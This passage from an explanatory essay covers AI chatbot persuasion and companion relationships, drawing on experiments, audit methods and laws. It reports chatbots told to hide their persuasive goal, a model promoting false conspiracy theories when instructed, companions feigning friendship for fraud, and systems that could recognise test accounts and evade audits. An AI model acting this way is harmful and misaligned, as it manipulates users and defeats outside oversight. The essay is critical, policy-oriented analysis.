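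An AI label should matter far more to someone who has spent a month confiding in a chatbot they believe is human, because the friendship depends on that belief. None of these studies tested this, because their conversations were between strangers. Labeling would be hard to enforce in such cases, since a swindler has every reason to leave the label off.

### Disclosing the purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for a specified side, use facts and evidence, and hide its goal. Opinions in this group moved by 6.3 points, half as much as in the other two groups.

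Everyone in the experiment, including the group without a label, had read that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. Knowing this evidently wasn't enough to make people wary. The instruction to hide the goal may have been the most alarming part of the disclosure, but the experiment disclosed everything together, so it can't show which part mattered. The disclosure also didn't discourage people from chatting. Those who saw it wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, an average of 3.4 against 3.0, although everyone had to complete two rounds and in real life some people might never have started.

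A more general warning can have a similar effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one on housing and one on 15 political questions. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a few sentences saying that a chatbot can sound confident while giving a one-sided account, and that people can prompt it to persuade or manipulate. In the two experiments combined, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%.

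The warning's protection was modest in absolute terms, at about 2 points out of 100 on housing and 3 on the other questions, because the chatbots hadn't moved people very far. The warning was no more effective when it told people which side the chatbot would argue. Trust in AI in general barely fell, so people seem to have become warier of this conversation without turning against chatbots.

Both studies measured opinions straight after one conversation, but a companion user might see the same notice every day for a year. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that people may get used to such disclosures. Nobody has tested one on users already attached to a chatbot. These users might find the warning more useful than someone new to the chatbot would, or dismiss it as an insult to a friend.

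People who suspect a chatbot of bias can also be less likely to give up a mistaken belief. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

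Among people who read the warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.20 points among people who had read nothing, so the warning weakened persuasion by 28%. The share who gave up the belief completely was 22% with the warning and 34% without it. The warning therefore led about one person in eight to keep a mistake they would otherwise have dropped. People who read it also wrote more and argued harder, which is what one would want from someone facing a manipulative chatbot.

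Longer training has the same drawback. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. This made them harder to persuade for legitimate purposes as well as manipulative ones.

### Limits on warmth, flattery and hidden agendas

Changing the chatbot can target false claims more selectively than warning its users. In the conspiracy experiments, instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments mainly weakened its case for false theories, whereas a warning can weaken true and false arguments alike. The instruction helps only if the chatbot's operator wants it to be accurate.

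A regulator could also limit relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claims to have feelings or to miss the user. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less attached to the cold chatbots but found them about as helpful, so a limit would probably reduce attachment without making assistants less helpful. Its effect on persuasion is still unknown.

Companies have little reason to adopt such a limit on their own, because people found the warm versions more engaging. The limit would also be hard to write into law, because "I'm sorry you had a bad day" could be ordinary politeness or the start of a bond.

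Restricting memory looks less promising as a way to prevent attachment, because memory made little difference to how close people felt in both trials that varied it. Privacy is still a good reason to limit what a companion stores. A narrower rule against companions pleading with users who say goodbye would be easy to check.

Some AI companies have rules against hidden agendas in their models. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should not manipulate people or pursue hidden agendas, and should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, prohibited a model from steering users towards its own agenda.

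Such rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Claude Opus 4.6 promoted false theories when the researchers in the conspiracy experiments told it to. The rules also do little to restrain the company that writes them, which can change the text, the training or the chatbot's instructions at any time. People outside the company need to be able to detect such changes.

### Comparing answers over time

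An auditor could ask a chatbot the same set of questions on contested subjects every week, using new accounts. Answers vary between attempts, so each question needs many repetitions. Raters who don't know when each answer was given then record which side it favours. If the balance suddenly changes, the auditor checks whether rival chatbots changed too, since real news should affect all of them. A shift in only one system suggests its maker altered something.

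Such an audit needn't cost much. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers normally favour one side of an issue and an update raises that share to 53%. An auditor would need about 4,350 answers from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Chen and colleagues estimated computing costs of 5 cents per conversation, so each round of 4,350 would cost a little over $200.

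Private, personalised conversations are much harder to check than broadcasts. A recording of a television advertisement shows exactly what the audience saw, and EU rules on political advertising require a label and the sponsor's name. A companion's answer depends on its persona, its memory and everything its user has told it. A hidden instruction could apply only to users who seem undecided about their vote, or only to users who have mentioned a divorce.

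Suppose an instruction affects one user in a thousand, and the companion acts on it in 3.4% of those users' conversations, the rate at which the assistant in the UBI experiment mentioned its subject. An auditor who creates random user profiles would need about 88,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The computing would cost only about $4,400. The bigger problems are that a single slanted sentence proves nothing and an invented profile has no real history. A company might also recognise the test accounts and treat them differently, as Volkswagen did when it programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test.

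Users don't reliably notice hidden persuasion, since people in the UBI experiment only slightly suspected the hidden argument. Users can donate their chat histories, as some Character.AI users have done, but they may withhold the private conversations where a companion might have the most influence.

The alternative is to let auditors inside the company. They could read the chatbot's instructions, see who changed them and when, and compare successive versions of the model. After Grok's outbursts about South Africa in May 2025, xAI said it would publish Grok's instructions. Publishing them makes a crude edit easier to catch but doesn't reveal changes in training. Auditors may also need to search real conversations, which can contain sexual fantasies and suicidal thoughts. As a compromise, the company could run the search itself and release only totals, as Anthropic did when it counted political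 conversations. Outsiders would then have to trust the count, unless an auditor could repeat it under supervision.

There seems to be no study showing that audits of this kind reduce a chatbot's influence. They most plausibly help by deterring employees from secretly adding a message, because the change would be recorded.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Labels and audits do little against operators who hide what they are doing. Gressel and colleagues tested moderation tools on simulated false friendships, and the tools detected none of them. Some researchers therefore want to reverse the burden of proof, so that human users show they are human.

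In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials". An issuer, such as a government, checks once that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then gives them a digital key. When they join a forum, their device uses the key to produce a mathematical proof that they hold a valid credential, without revealing which one. The forum always receives the same pseudonym for that person, so nobody can open a hundred accounts there. Another site receives a different pseudonym, so the two sites can't match their records.

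This would make the synthetic consensus that Schroeder and colleagues fear harder to create, because one operator could no longer pose as a circle of friends. It would do less to stop a single false friend, because a credential shows only that a person opened the account. That person can still let an AI write every message, or rent the account out. A scam division with 300 staff, like the one in Myanmar, would have up to 300 valid credentials. If AI kept up 100 friendships per credential, the division could befriend 30,000 people, or surround 10,000 people with three false friends each.

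People lose privacy mainly when they enrol. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises to stop anyone signing up twice, and in 2024 the Spanish and Portuguese data protection authorities ordered it to stop collecting this data temporarily. Using official documents avoids the scan but excludes people who have none. Good cryptography can keep a forum from learning who someone is, but the issuer still decides who counts as a person. A government that issues the only accepted credential could silence a dissident by withdrawing it.

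A milder scheme would verify the AI agents instead. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest that agents could use digital identity wallets to show what they are and what they have permission to do. This would help identify honest agents, but an impostor would not use a wallet.

### What the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act contains both a disclosure duty and a ban on manipulation. The disclosure duty, Article 50(1), requires companies to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that amendments that July postponed other parts of the Act but not this duty.

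The European Commission reads that exception narrowly and lists AI companions and social media bots among the systems the duty covers. It considers one clear notice usually enough, but thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where users may form emotional attachments. It also says an AI agent should disclose on whose behalf it acts. This comes closer to what worked in the British experiment, but it doesn't tell users the agent's purpose. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

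The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025. It covers an AI system only if all of these conditions are met:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- someone therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken
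- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Loneliness isn't on the list, and whether it counts as a social situation is debatable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine for breaking either ban at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

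A chatbot that feigns friendship to talk someone out of their savings seems to meet every condition of the ban. DLA Piper (2025) gives a similar example of a banned practice, in which a chatbot imitates the voice of a friend or relative to commit fraud. Quiet political persuasion probably falls outside the ban. The UBI assistant hid its aim, which looks deceptive, but an average shift of 1 percentage point doesn't show whose decision changed, and a new opinion about a basic income is hardly a significant harm. The distortion must also go beyond "lawful persuasion", as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes.

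American laws on AI companions mostly address dangers other than persuasion. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take steps against sexual content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar procedure for self-harm, and a notice that the user is talking to an AI at the start of a conversation and every three hours thereafter.

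Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would never see a reminder that appears after three hours. Neither law covers a companion that tells its user how to vote, as long as it discloses that it is an AI.

An older Californian law, in force since 2019, does concern persuasion. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to influence a purchase or a vote. Disclosure is a complete defence, so companions that are openly bots may still try to persuade their users. The experiments on labels suggest that these companions would lose little persuasive power by disclosing what they are.

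Senators from both parties introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to disclose that it is an AI at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it would have to be reintroduced.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that set the strictest limits on persuasion. The final version may differ. The draft banned emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions, and services designed to replace human contact or control users' psychology. It also called for reminders after two hours of continuous use, for a human to step in when a user threatens suicide, and for a guardian's consent before minors use emotional companions.

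| Law or proposal | Persuasion | Disclosure of AI | Self-harm | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Yes | No separate rule | Notices suited to children |
| California, SB 243 | No | If people could be misled | Yes | Yes |
| California, 2019 bot law | Only disguised bots seeking a sale or a vote | Yes, as a defence | No | No |
| New York | No | Yes | Yes | No separate rule |
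| GUARD Act, as introduced | No | Yes | Yes, for minors | Ban on companions |
| China, December 2025 draft | Emotional manipulation | Yes | Yes | Guardian's consent |

### Free speech, paternalism and lost companions

Rules about persuasion give a government power over what people may hear. A state could use them to replace a company's influence over its citizens with its own. The Chinese draft illustrates this danger, since it also required training data to conform to "socialist core values". In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech makes a ban on persuasive chatbots hard to defend, although courts have not settled how far it covers their output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used the chatbot.

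Requiring a company to disclose its chatbot's instructions restricts speech much less than banning an argument, and disclosure halved persuasion in the one experiment that tested it. But it is hard to decide when a company must disclose. Every chatbot has some slant from its training, and a firm that wants to be safe could attach the warning to every conversation, so that people stop reading it. Requiring disclosure only when somebody has instructed or paid for a chatbot to promote a particular view would be easier to enforce, but would miss unintended bias.

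Others object that adults can choose their own friends, including artificial ones with strong opinions. People take advice from partisan newspapers and devout relatives without a warning label, and it isn't obvious why a companion should be different. The best reply is that people know the newspaper's agenda. Someone who picks a vegan companion and hears about veganism has got what they chose, but someone whose companion changes its views overnight because its instructions were edited has not. This argument supports disclosure for adults much better than it supports limits on warmth.

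Those limits also hurt people who love their companions, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. The trials can't measure what a devoted user would lose, because they mostly recruited people who hadn't been looking for a companion. Repeated reminders could also do harm if a lonely person has to read several times a day that nobody is there. A rule against selling influence over users would avoid most of this harm, because it would only stop the maker from letting advertisers or campaigns pay for what the companion says, and the companion could stay as affectionate as before.
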